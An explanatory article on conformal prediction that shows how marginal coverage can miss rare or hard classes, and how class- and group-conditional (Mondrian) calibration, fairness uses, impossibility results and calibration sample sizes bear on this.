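# Class-conditional and group-conditional coverage guarantees in conformal prediction

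## Why average coverage can miss a rare class

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error rate on the output of a predictive model. For a classifier, it returns a prediction set rather than a single label. This set is a list of candidate labels that contains the true label with a probability the user picks beforehand, say 90%. When the target is a number, the set is an interval. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s onwards, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026). Much of its appeal is that it works with any model and needs very weak assumptions about the data.

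The 90% is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when the prediction sets always miss a rare class. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, imagine a doctor whose software lists possible diagnoses for CT scans of the head. The lists contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, but they never include an intracranial haemorrhage, because covering the common and fairly harmless conditions is enough to reach 90%. The doctor would want the 90% to hold among patients with a haemorrhage too. Class-conditional guarantees apply the 90% to each class separately, and group-conditional guarantees apply it to each group.

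### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to train the model and to set the error rate. Suppose a developer has trained a neural network to label images. The network's last step is usually a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into positive numbers, one per label, that add up to one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that a softmax output of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance, because the network may have overfitted its training data. Adding labels until their outputs total 0.9 is therefore not a reliable way to build a 90% set, so the developer first corrects the outputs with fresh labelled examples.

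1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger when label y fits input x less well according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the softmax output for y. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the miscoverage level, the tolerated probability of leaving out the true label, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 the position is 90. If the position is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
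4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label. The prediction set consists of all labels whose score is no larger than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and the softmax outputs for a new image are 0.70 for "car", 0.27 for "pedestrian" and 0.03 for "wheelchair user". The scores are 0.30, 0.73 and 0.97, so the prediction set is {car, pedestrian}. Sets are smaller when the model is more certain, so a clearer image with an output of 0.95 for "car" gets the set {car}.

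### Why the set contains the true label

The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the n + 1 examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Calibration images from summer followed by a test image from winter are not, because snow makes it possible to tell which image came last.

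Given exchangeability, the proof is short. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the true label's score is no larger than the threshold. Nobody knows that score at the time of use, but together with the n calibration scores it makes n + 1 numbers. These numbers are also exchangeable, because the developer fixed the score function without using any of the examples. Leaving ties aside, the test score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1). With k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, this chance is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). For example, it is 90/100 when n = 99 and α = 0.1. Ties can only raise coverage further.

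The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's quality. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, even scores that were random noise would give valid sets, which would be random collections of labels large enough to contain the true label at the required rate. A good model makes the sets smaller.

The 90% coverage probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the test case. Coverage with the one calibration set a developer actually has may therefore be somewhat above or below 90%. Statisticians call the property marginal coverage because the test case is drawn from the whole population, common and rare classes together.

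### A weighted sum

Write C(x) for the prediction set at input x, and p(y) for the share of cases whose true label is y. The class-conditional coverage of y is the probability that the set contains the true label among cases whose true label is y. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, write marginal coverage as a sum of these coverages, each weighted by the prevalence of its class:

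P(Y ∈ C(X)) = Σ p(y) · P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y), with the sum running over all classes y.

Suppose a developer of a driver-assistance system has 10,000 calibration images of road users: 9,000 cars, 950 pedestrians and 50 wheelchair users. The target coverage is 90% (α = 0.1), and the proportions on the street match those in the calibration set. Wheelchair users then have a weight of 0.005 in average coverage. If the prediction sets go from always including the correct label for wheelchair users to never including it, average coverage falls by 0.5 percentage points. The system can miss every wheelchair user and still reach 90% average coverage if its coverage is about 90.45% on cars and pedestrians taken together.

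| Class | Share of images | Even coverage | Wheelchair users omitted | Mostly cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 90% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Pedestrians | 9.5% | 90% | 86% | 10% |
| Wheelchair users | 0.5% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **90.00%** | **90.07%** | **90.05%** |

All three patterns in the table meet the marginal guarantee, and the procedure can produce any of them. The threshold is the 9,001st-lowest calibration score (⌈10,001 × 0.9⌉ = 9,001), which leaves 999 calibration images above it. The calibration set contains 1,000 images of pedestrians and wheelchair users. If every car image scores lower than all of these, the threshold is the lowest score among the 1,000 images of people, and the other 999 score above it.

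The 50 wheelchair users also have very little effect on the threshold. It would be the 8,951st of the other 9,950 scores if all 50 of their scores were at the bottom of the ranking, and the 9,001st if they were all at the top. The network's performance on wheelchair users can therefore move the threshold by only about half a percent of the ranking.

A shared threshold under-covers a class when that class has higher scores than the rest, and the rarer the class, the less its under-coverage affects the average. Rarity alone does not cause under-coverage. If wheelchair users' scores had the same distribution as everybody else's, the threshold would cover them at the same rate. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) names both hard and rare classes as the ones that a single threshold under-covers. Rare classes are often hard because the network has few examples of them to learn from.

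### How large the gaps are in practice

A class can have low coverage because it is hard to classify, even if it isn't rare. Ding and colleagues ran standard conformal prediction with a 90% target on 50,000 randomly sampled images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs, so the prediction sets left out the right answer for almost half of the water jugs. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so rarity doesn't explain the low coverage. Presumably water jugs are harder to classify because they look like many other vessels, while flamingos look like little else.

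More calibration data does not close this kind of gap. In the same paper's main experiments, with one minus the softmax output as the score, class-conditional coverage on ImageNet was on average 5.2 percentage points away from 90%, whether the calibration set had 10 or 75 images per class. Extra data makes the threshold estimate more precise, but the gap arises because all classes share one threshold. Changing the score helped more. Adaptive prediction sets, which score a label by adding up softmax outputs from the most probable label down to that one, halved the average gap to about 2.6 points, but increased the average set size from 1.9 labels to about 26.

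The gaps can be far wider when one class is much rarer than the other. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, ran tests on 15 two-class datasets from areas such as credit, fraud, medicine and industrial failure, in which the rarer class made up 0.17% to 30% of cases. With a shared threshold, coverage of the rarer class fell below 1% where the imbalance was greatest. Using a separate threshold for each class raised that class's coverage by an average of 61.7 percentage points across seven kinds of classifier and three techniques for correcting their probabilities.

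Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, found the same pattern in models that predict properties of molecules. On a dataset about which compounds cross from the blood into the brain, overall coverage was 90.2%, but coverage was 98.1% for the common class and 64.8% for the rare one. On a nearly balanced dataset, coverage of the smaller class was still 89.4%. In another dataset, about 8% of compounds had failed clinical trials for toxicity, and coverage of this toxic class fell to 4.2%. That last figure is imprecise because each test split held only about 28 toxic compounds, but it is too far below 90% for sampling error to plausibly explain the gap.

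With two classes, the weighted sum implies that the rare class's shortfall from overall coverage equals the common class's surplus over it, multiplied by the ratio of common to rare examples. In the blood-to-brain dataset, the surplus is 7.9 points and the ratio is about 3.3, which predicts a shortfall of about 26 points; the measured shortfall is 25.4. For wheelchair users against all other road users, the ratio is 199 to 1, so a surplus of less than half a point can offset a shortfall of 90 points. Which class falls short depends on the scores, not on this arithmetic. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov found that, across three types of model, the gap varied with how good the model's probabilities already were on the rare class.

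### Guarantees for classes and groups

A class-conditional guarantee requires the chosen coverage in every class:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every class y.

A group-conditional guarantee requires it in every group of a list fixed in advance. Features may define the groups (images taken at night), or labels, or both together (pedestrians at night). If g(x, y) denotes the group of a case, the requirement is

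P(Y ∈ C(X) | g(X, Y) = k) ≥ 1 − α for every group k.

Classes are thus a special case of groups. When every case belongs to exactly one group, marginal coverage is a weighted sum of the group coverages, so coverage in each group implies marginal coverage. But marginal coverage does not imply coverage in each group. Angelopoulos and Bates give a simple counterexample in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B have 90% marginal coverage.

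Coverage differs from accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the model's single best guess is right. A network may guess right for only half of the wheelchair users and still cover 90% of them if its sets are large enough. A set that lists every label has perfect coverage but is useless, so a coverage figure means little without the size of the sets.

Class-conditional coverage is also conditional on the true label, which the user does not have. It measures how often the set contains "wheelchair user" when the picture shows one. A driver-assistance system needs the reverse probability, that the picture shows a wheelchair user when the set contains that label, and this can be very different. Suppose the sets contain the label for 45 of the 50 wheelchair users (90%) and for 5% of the cars, which is 450 cars. Even if no pedestrian's set contains the label, only 45 of the 495 images whose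 sets contain it, or one in eleven, show a wheelchair user.

Calibration is a separate property, and it does not guarantee coverage for a rare class. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a label a probability of 70%, the label is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This averages over cases with the same stated probability, whatever their true class. For example, a model could ignore the image and always output 0.9 for "car", 0.095 for "pedestrian" and 0.005 for "wheelchair user". In the road-user population, this model is perfectly calibrated and 90% accurate. Its scores are 0.1 for every car, 0.905 for every pedestrian and 0.995 for every wheelchair user. The 9,001st smallest calibration score is 0.905, so every prediction set is {car, pedestrian}. Average coverage is 99.5%, well above the target, but coverage for wheelchair users is 0%.

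No one would deploy such a model, but decent models can fail in the same way. In Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov's study, the random forest covered the rare class 64.8% of the time but had an expected calibration error of 0.041, so its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about four percentage points on average. A team that checked only accuracy, calibration and overall coverage would have had no reason to examine coverage of the rare class.

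### Which groups, how much data, and data from where

Someone has to choose which groups get a coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for continuous features, no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage at every possible input without further assumptions about the data. When the quantity to predict is a number, such a method would have to return intervals of infinite length at least 90% of the time. The list of groups therefore has to be finite, and any group left off it has no guarantee. In the road-user example, a method could cover 90% of wheelchair users and still miss every one who is out after dark, if few enough of them are.

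Fifty wheelchair users may be too few to calibrate with, and each new group divides the same labelled data more finely. Real problems can have thousands of classes. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) worked with two image collections, mostly of plants and animals, with 1,081 and 8,142 classes, many of which had very few examples. They report that existing methods left practitioners a choice between small prediction sets that cover the rare classes poorly and extremely large sets that cover them well.

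The calibration data must also resemble the cases in use. The rank argument requires exchangeability, and a guarantee for one class requires it within that class. If the 50 images show wheelchair users on dry pavements in daylight, the guarantee does not extend to wheelchair users on a wet road at night, whatever the threshold and however many more images like these the developer collects.

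## Calibrating each class or group separately

A shared threshold fails a hard class because the scores of all the other classes help to set it. The remedy is to give each class its own threshold, computed only from that class's calibration examples, and the same works for groups. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases consist of separate rectangles. Vladimir Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman introduced it in a 2003 working paper, *Mondrian Confidence Machine*. Algorithmic Learning in Random World's list *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)* describes the method only as a simple modification with better conditional properties.

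### The procedure

Training and scoring stay as they were. Only the calibration changes.

1. Divide all possible pairs of an input x and a label y into cells, so that every pair belongs to exactly one cell, g(x, y). The cells can be classes, groups defined by features, or combinations such as "pedestrian at night".
2. Sort the calibration examples into their cells. Write n_k for the number in cell k.
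3. In each cell, rank the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n_k + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cell's threshold. If the position is larger than n_k, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new input x, go through all possible labels. For each label y, find the cell into which the pair (x, y) would fall, and admit y if its score is no larger than that cell's threshold.

With classes as cells and α = 0.1, the 10,000 calibration images of road users give three thresholds.

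| Class | Calibration images | Rank of the threshold | Coverage if no scores tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 9,000 | 8,101st | 90.00% |
| Pedestrians | 950 | 856th | 90.01% |
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 46th | 90.20% |

Under the shared threshold, all 50 wheelchair users could score too high. Now at most four of them can.

Suppose the thresholds for "car", "pedestrian" and "wheelchair user" are 0.78, 0.86 and 0.98, instead of the shared 0.80. The earlier image had scores of 0.30, 0.73 and 0.97 for these classes. Each score is below the threshold for its class, so the prediction set grows from {car, pedestrian} to all three labels. A clearer image, with outputs of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, still gets the set {car}. "Wheelchair user" now enters the set whenever its output is at least 0.02, and this will happen for many pictures of cars. The network gives some real wheelchair users very low probabilities,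 and a threshold high enough to cover them also adds the label to the sets for other images.

Calibrating each class separately produces very large sets when the model cannot tell the classes apart. Under a shared threshold, the model that ignores the image gave the set {car, pedestrian} every time. With separate thresholds of 0.1, 0.905 and 0.995, it gives all three labels every time. These sets don't help a driver, but they let the developer see the problem without counting errors class by class.

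### Why the true class can stay unknown

The procedure can use a separate threshold for each class without knowing the image's true class, because it compares each label's score with the threshold for that label. If the image shows a wheelchair user, the prediction set contains the correct label exactly when the score for "wheelchair user" is within that class's threshold. Including "car" or "pedestrian" as well makes the set larger but doesn't change its coverage.

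The procedure amounts to one hypothesis test per label. The test for "wheelchair user" provisionally adds the new image to the 50 wheelchair users in the calibration set and computes the share of these 51 images that score at least as high as the new one. This share is a p-value, and the label stays in the prediction set if the p-value exceeds α. If six of the 50 score 0.97 or more, a new image with a score of 0.97 has a p-value of 7/51, or about 0.14, so the label stays.

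If features define a group, the system has to recognise the group while in use, which it can't do by trying out labels. A clock and a calendar are enough to identify "images taken at night", but a group such as "images taken through a dirty lens" helps only if the vehicle can detect the dirt. If it can't, the developer can use the largest threshold among the groups to which the image might belong. The resulting set includes every label that the correct group's threshold would have admitted, so the coverage guarantee still holds, but the sets are larger.

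### Why the guarantee holds

The proof applies the earlier rank argument inside a cell. Angelopoulos and colleagues line up the n calibration examples and the test example in n + 1 positions. They condition on which positions hold examples from a cell k, supposing that the test example is one of them. Shuffling only the examples in those positions leaves the list of positions unchanged. Since all n + 1 examples are exchangeable, every order of the examples within the cell is equally likely, given the list. The n_k calibration examples in the cell and the test example are therefore exchangeable.

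From here the rank argument is the same as before, with n_k in place of n. If no scores tie, it gives

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | g(X, Y) = k) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n_k + 1).

The lower bound also holds when scores are tied. For the 50 wheelchair users, the bounds are 90% and just under 92%. These bounds apply to coverage averaged over possible calibration sets, and coverage with one particular set of 50 images can be noticeably lower.

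The argument uses exchangeability only within a cell, so the guarantee for wheelchair users still holds if they become more common, as long as pictures of them look the same as before.

### True classes and predicted classes

Groups can also be based on a classifier's predicted classes, as in the example in *Conditional Conformal Prediction*, a page in the manual of the Python library MAPIE. Each image belongs to the class with the highest softmax output, whatever its true class. MAPIE has no ready-made Mondrian tool, and the manual recommends splitting the data by group and running conformal prediction separately on each part. This is easy with predicted classes, because the predicted class is available for every new image.

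The resulting guarantee does not extend to pedestrians, because a pedestrian whom the network mistakes for a car falls into the "predicted car" group. Suppose the network labels 9,100 calibration images as cars, of which 8,900 show cars, 180 show pedestrians and 20 show wheelchair users. Coverage in the group can be 97.8% even if the prediction sets omit the right label for all 200 people.

When the score is one minus the softmax output, a good network tends to produce this failure. The group's threshold is the 8,191st smallest of its 9,100 scores. If the network gives at least 8,191 of the real cars an output above 0.5 for "car", the threshold is below 0.5. A label then needs an output above 0.5 to enter the set, and only the top label, which is "car" throughout this group, can have one. Every set in the group is therefore either {car} or empty, and none of the 200 people is covered. If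 each true class is calibrated separately instead, the same 180 pedestrians are among the 950 used to set the pedestrian threshold. At most 94 of those 950 have scores above the threshold, so the right label is in the set for at least 86 of the 180.

Grouping images by predicted class lets a user check how often the sets contain the true class among images that the network labels as cars. This is useful to someone who sees only the prediction. A developer who needs guarantees for both predicted and true classes can make a group for each combination of the two. Three classes give nine groups, some of which will contain very few images.

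### Error rates for each class

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) worked out the Mondrian version of split conformal prediction. He imagined a predictor with an overall error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarked that both groups could object to the 5% figure.

Vovk's experiment used 4,601 messages, each either spam or legitimate email. He trained a classifier on 2,602 of them, calibrated on 999 and tested on 1,000, with a miscoverage level of 5%. Averaged over eight random repetitions, a shared threshold left out the right label for 3.64% of the legitimate email and 9.06% of the spam. Separate thresholds brought these figures to 5.10% and 5.15%, while the share of sets containing both labels rose only slightly, from 0.4% to 1.2%. Vovk also showed how to build a spam filter from one of the two thresholds. The filter rejects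 a message only if the label "email" fails its test, so it rejects at most the chosen share of legitimate messages. In 2015 Löfström, Boström and colleagues studied the same method under the name label-conditional conformal prediction.

The error rate α can differ between classes. *Class-wise confidence for debt prediction in real estate management* (Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau, 2021) describes predicting which tenants in French social housing would fall into debt. Only 7.89% of the 28,566 examples were of tenants in debt, and a shared threshold under-covered them. Separate thresholds corrected this when the researchers split the data at random or by tenant, but worked less well when they calibrated on 2018 data and tested on 2019 data. The landlords, however, cared most about not sending social workers to tenants who could pay. Messoudi and colleagues therefore let the user set the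 overall error rate and the rate for tenants without debt, and calculated the rate for debtors from these, since the overall rate is a weighted sum of the two class rates.

This can leave the rare class with very little protection. If the user tolerates errors for 15% of all tenants but only 10% of those without debt, the formula gives a tolerated error rate of about 73% for debtors. Users therefore learn little from a claim that a system has class-conditional guarantees until the developer states α for each class.

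### Equalized coverage

In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) apply separate calibration to fairness. They propose that a system that informs decisions about people should give intervals with the same coverage in every protected group, such as each race or sex, and call this equalized coverage. The upper bound in the guarantee matters here because, with the lower bound alone, one group could have 90% coverage and another 100%.

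They tested the idea on a US survey of 15,656 people, 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white, by predicting a score for how much each person used medical services, on a logarithmic scale. One type of interval extended equally far above and below a neural network's estimate of the mean. The other used quantile regression, in which the network estimates a low and a high percentile of the outcome, so the interval can be wider for people who are harder to predict. The table shows averages over 40 random splits, with 90% target coverage and one network for both groups.

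| Interval | Thresholds | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the mean | Shared | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Around the mean | Separate | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Quantile regression | Shared | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile regression | Separate | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

Quantile regression came close to equal coverage even with shared thresholds. A score that adapts to the difficulty of a case can remove much of the coverage gap between groups, though only separate calibration guarantees equal coverage. Romano and colleagues also tried training a separate network for each group, which made the intervals slightly longer. A single model can instead be trained on all groups and calibrated separately for each, so a small group benefits from the shared training data and still has its own threshold.

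White people got wider intervals than non-white people, which could itself seem unfair. Romano and colleagues reply that the width shows decision makers where the model predicts badly, and that the right response is to find out why and perhaps collect better data. They also acknowledge that the method needs to know each person's group, which the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use.

*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) argues that equal coverage of whole groups is too coarse, and proposes equal coverage among people from different groups who have the same outcome. It finds that the two requirements generally conflict. Suppose, for example, that in both groups coverage is 95% for people who use few medical services and 70% for people who use many. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other use few, overall coverage is 90% in the first group and 82.5% in the second.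 If the list of labels is finite, a developer can avoid the conflict by calibrating each combination of group and label separately to 90% coverage. However, each combination then has fewer calibration examples, and the method needs a finite list of values, which a continuous outcome doesn't have.

### What separate thresholds cost on imbalanced data

The spam experiment may understate the drawbacks of separate thresholds, since the classifier separated the two kinds of message well and neither was very rare. The benchmark by Singh and colleagues, published in July 2026, is a harder test. In its 3,150 runs, separate thresholds raised average coverage of the rarer class from 30.5% to 92.2%. The worst case was a dataset on failures in the air pressure systems of Scania trucks, where failures made up 1.7% of the records. With gradient-boosted models, coverage of these failures rose from 0.8%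 to 89.8%. Adaptive prediction sets, which change the score without separating the classes, reached only 55.6% on average across the benchmark.

But the average set grew from 1.04 labels to 1.36, and with only two classes, a set of two labels excludes neither. Singh and colleagues send a case to a human reviewer unless its set contains exactly one label, and the share of cases sent to review rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. The new average and review rate imply that about 37% of the sets contained both labels and about 1% were empty. A variant that takes the costs of errors into account covered 97.7% of the rarer class, but it sent 71.9% of all cases to review.

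Whether this is worth it depends on what a review costs compared with a missed fraud or a broken-down truck. Singh and colleagues report savings, but their cost figures are hard to rely on because they give two average costs per case, 0.340 and 0.510, for the same baseline (a classifier with a cost-adjusted cut-off and no human review). The coverage and review figures don't depend on these costs.

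### Why cells cannot shrink to single inputs

Each class and group can have its own threshold, but this division cannot continue until every input has one. The impossibility result mentioned earlier rules out a guarantee for each individual input, such as the image in front of the camera. The result goes back to Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and Vovk extended it to classification. It is not specific to conformal prediction.

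In their version of the proof, Angelopoulos and colleagues take any image x, say of an obvious car, and any label, say "wheelchair user". They then construct a second population, identical to the real one except that one case in ten million is an exact copy of x with the label "wheelchair user". If the real population practically never produces x, then x almost always has that label in the second population. A method with 90% coverage at every input, whatever the population, must therefore include "wheelchair user" in the set for x at least 90% of the time in the second population.

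But the method can use only its sample, and a sample of 10,000 examples from the second population has at most a 0.1% chance of containing even one planted copy. Because the two populations almost always yield the same data, the method must also include "wheelchair user" at least 89.9% of the time in the real population. Making the planted copies even rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%.

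The same reasoning applies to every label, so the expected size of the set is at least 90% of the number of labels, or 2.7 of the three kinds of road user and 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A method that ignores the image and returns all labels 90% of the time and none otherwise does just as well. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but hardly any occurs twice, so the argument applies almost unchanged. It no longer holds if a particular input recurs often, because the developer can then collect examples of it and give it its own cell.

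*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether any guarantees between the marginal one and this impossible one are achievable. One candidate requires 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least some share δ of the population, without listing the groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a crude way to achieve this, which is to lower the overall miscoverage level from α to αδ. Even if all the errors fall on a single group with share δ, its miscoverage is then at most α.

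For groups as small as the wheelchair users, δ is 0.005 and the overall target becomes 99.95%. With 10,000 calibration images, the shared threshold is the 9,996th smallest score. If the wheelchair users have the 50 highest scores, this is the 46th smallest of theirs, the same threshold that separate calibration gives them. But this threshold now also applies to "car" and "pedestrian", so those labels enter many more sets. With a list of groups, the developer can loosen the threshold only for the groups that need it. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) still lists guarantees by group and by label among the main ways around the impossibility result.

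### Why the groups must come before the scores

The developer must also choose the groups before looking at the calibration scores. The proof requires a cell's membership to stay the same when the examples in it are shuffled. If the developer used the scores to decide which examples belong to the cell, the calibration examples would have been selected in a way that the test example was not.

Defining groups by their calibration scores can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cameras, each of which contributes one calibration image, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every camera. The developer notices that about half the cameras have a calibration score below 0.5 and treats them as a separate group. The 90% threshold for this group is then about 0.45. New images from these cameras still have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the group's coverage is only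 about 45%. For the remaining cameras, the threshold is about 0.95 and coverage is about 95%. Overall coverage drops to about 70%, so the developer loses the marginal guarantee as well.

The developer can use the training data to define the groups, since those examples play no part in calibration. Groups may also depend on the trained model, as predicted classes do. If the developer finds an unexpected weakness in the calibration scores, for example with pedestrians in the rain, they can add a cell for it but must then calibrate again with fresh examples. Every case must still belong to exactly one cell. A pedestrian in the rain at night belongs to two overlapping groups, so the developer must either divide the cells further or use a method that allows overlaps.

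## How many examples a rare class needs

Fifty calibration images of wheelchair users are enough for some coverage guarantees but not others. Nine images give a usable threshold for 90% coverage. To be 95% sure that the finished system covers at least 90% of wheelchair users, the developer needs at least 29 images. To be 95% sure of this for 20 classes at once, they need at least 57 images of each. For 99% coverage, these numbers are roughly ten times as large.

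### Getting a finite threshold

A class's threshold has rank ⌈(n_k + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among its n_k calibration scores, so a finite threshold requires

n_k ≥ 1/α − 1.

A class needs at least 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and, as Ding and colleagues point out, the class enters every prediction set regardless of its scores. With 50 examples of wheelchair users, the highest target that gives a finite threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. If the developer asks for 99%, every set contains "wheelchair user", including the sets for obvious cars, so the label carries no information.

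A few more examples than the minimum can make the prediction sets larger. With 9 to 18 examples, the threshold is the largest score. The largest of 18 scores tends to be higher than the largest of 9, so average coverage rises from 90% to 94.7%. With 19 examples, the threshold becomes the second-largest score, and average coverage returns to 90%.

### Could a cleverer rule manage with fewer?

Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that if a class has n_k examples and n_k + 1 is less than 1/α, a rule that uses only those examples cannot both keep the guarantee and return an informative threshold. They call this limit a support barrier.

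Suppose a rule with a 90% coverage target computes a threshold t from the scores of eight images, and t is below the highest possible score. A ninth image could then have a score that is above t and differs from the other eight. If all nine images are shuffled and the last becomes the test image, they are exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee should hold. But the ninth image comes last with probability 1/9, and the rule then computes t from the original eight scores and misses the test image. Its miss rate is therefore at least 11.1%, which exceeds the permitted 10%. The same argument works for any eight scores, so the rule must always return the highest possible score.

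The proof assumes that the rule ignores the order of the examples, since otherwise it might not return t again after the shuffle. It also assumes that thresholds come from a continuous range with finite ends, so that an unused value above t always exists. A coarse grid may have no such value, and Aldirawi and Guo give a small example in which a rule escapes the barrier. For rules that use the order or choose from a grid, they prove only the weaker result that the rule must return the maximum when the calibration examples show no loss at any threshold.

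The rule must also be deterministic. A developer with eight examples could choose the threshold at random, using the largest score with probability 0.9 and infinity otherwise. The miss rate would then be 0.9 × 1/9, exactly 10%. This satisfies the average guarantee, but 90% of the time the developer gets a threshold that covers 88.9% on average, and the rest of the time the label is included in every prediction set.

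The barrier applies to rules that must work for every exchangeable population. A developer who knows the rough shape of the score distribution, or who borrows calibration data from other classes, may need fewer examples.

A class needs more calibration examples when some errors count for more than others. Aldirawi and Guo work with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from omitted labels to any bounded loss that cannot rise as the set grows. If the largest possible loss is B, a class needs n_k + 1 ≥ B/α. In one experiment, a model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. The loss was the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the set, so it could reach 4. With a target average loss of 0.1, each grade needed at least 39 calibration images. Grade 3 had 23.5 on average and got the maximum threshold in all 100 random splits,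 so every set contained it. A single threshold for all grades avoided this but gave grade 3 an average loss of 0.248, more than twice the target.

### Coverage with the calibration set at hand

The 50 wheelchair users are enough for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, but the 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Coverage with the set the developer actually drew is called realised coverage, and an exact formula describes how much it varies from set to set.

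Let F(t) be the share of all wheelchair users whose score is at most t, which is the realised coverage for the class when the threshold is t. Assume the scores vary continuously, so there are no ties. If a randomly chosen wheelchair user has score S, then F(S) is that person's percentile in the class, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fifty independent calibration images therefore give 50 independent random percentiles. The threshold is the 46th-smallest score, so realised coverage is the 46th-smallest of these percentiles.

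More generally, take the r-th smallest of n random percentiles. For it to lie near some value u, r − 1 of the others must fall below u and n − r above it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the density

n! / ((r − 1)! (n − r)!) · u^(r−1) · (1 − u)^(n−r).

This is the Beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r. Its mean is r/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank argument. For the wheelchair users it is Beta(46, 5), with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on the network or the type of image, so a better network does not make coverage more predictable.

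The chance of a shortfall follows from a simple count. Realised coverage is below a value c exactly when at least 46 of the 50 percentiles are below c, so that at most four are above it. Each percentile is above c with probability 1 − c, independently of the others, so

P(coverage < c) = P(Binomial(50, 1 − c) ≤ 4).

The table applies this formula to several sizes of calibration set, always with a 90% target.

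| Calibration examples | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Below 85% | Below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 43% | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 45% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 48% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

More calibration examples make shortfalls below 90% coverage smaller, but not less likely. The chance of a shortfall approaches one half, because the threshold is set for an average coverage of almost exactly 90% and the actual coverage can fall on either side. With 1,000 examples, coverage lies between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). With 50 examples, the figure is only 36%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration examples sufficient for most purposes, but a rare class seldom has that many.

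The first row matters most when there are many classes. A developer who calibrates 1,000 classes separately, with 10 examples each, should expect about 107 of them to have coverage below 80%, even though every class has a valid 90% guarantee. Ding and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical.

The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, but the derivation of the Beta distribution above also assumes independent draws from one distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that dependence among the calibration examples changes the distribution of the ranked scores. Suppose the 50 images are ten nearly identical video frames of each of five people. The 46th-smallest score then belongs to the highest-scoring person, so the threshold is effectively the largest of five scores. For new people, coverage averages 5/6, or about 83%, and has about a one-in-three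 chance of falling below 80%. The developer should therefore count people, or at least distinct encounters, rather than frames.

### Choosing a threshold with high confidence

A developer who will use only one calibration set may prefer a guarantee about the coverage that set gives. Under a high-confidence guarantee, realised coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the chance that coverage falls below 90% is at most 5%. Statisticians also call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") or training-conditional guarantee.

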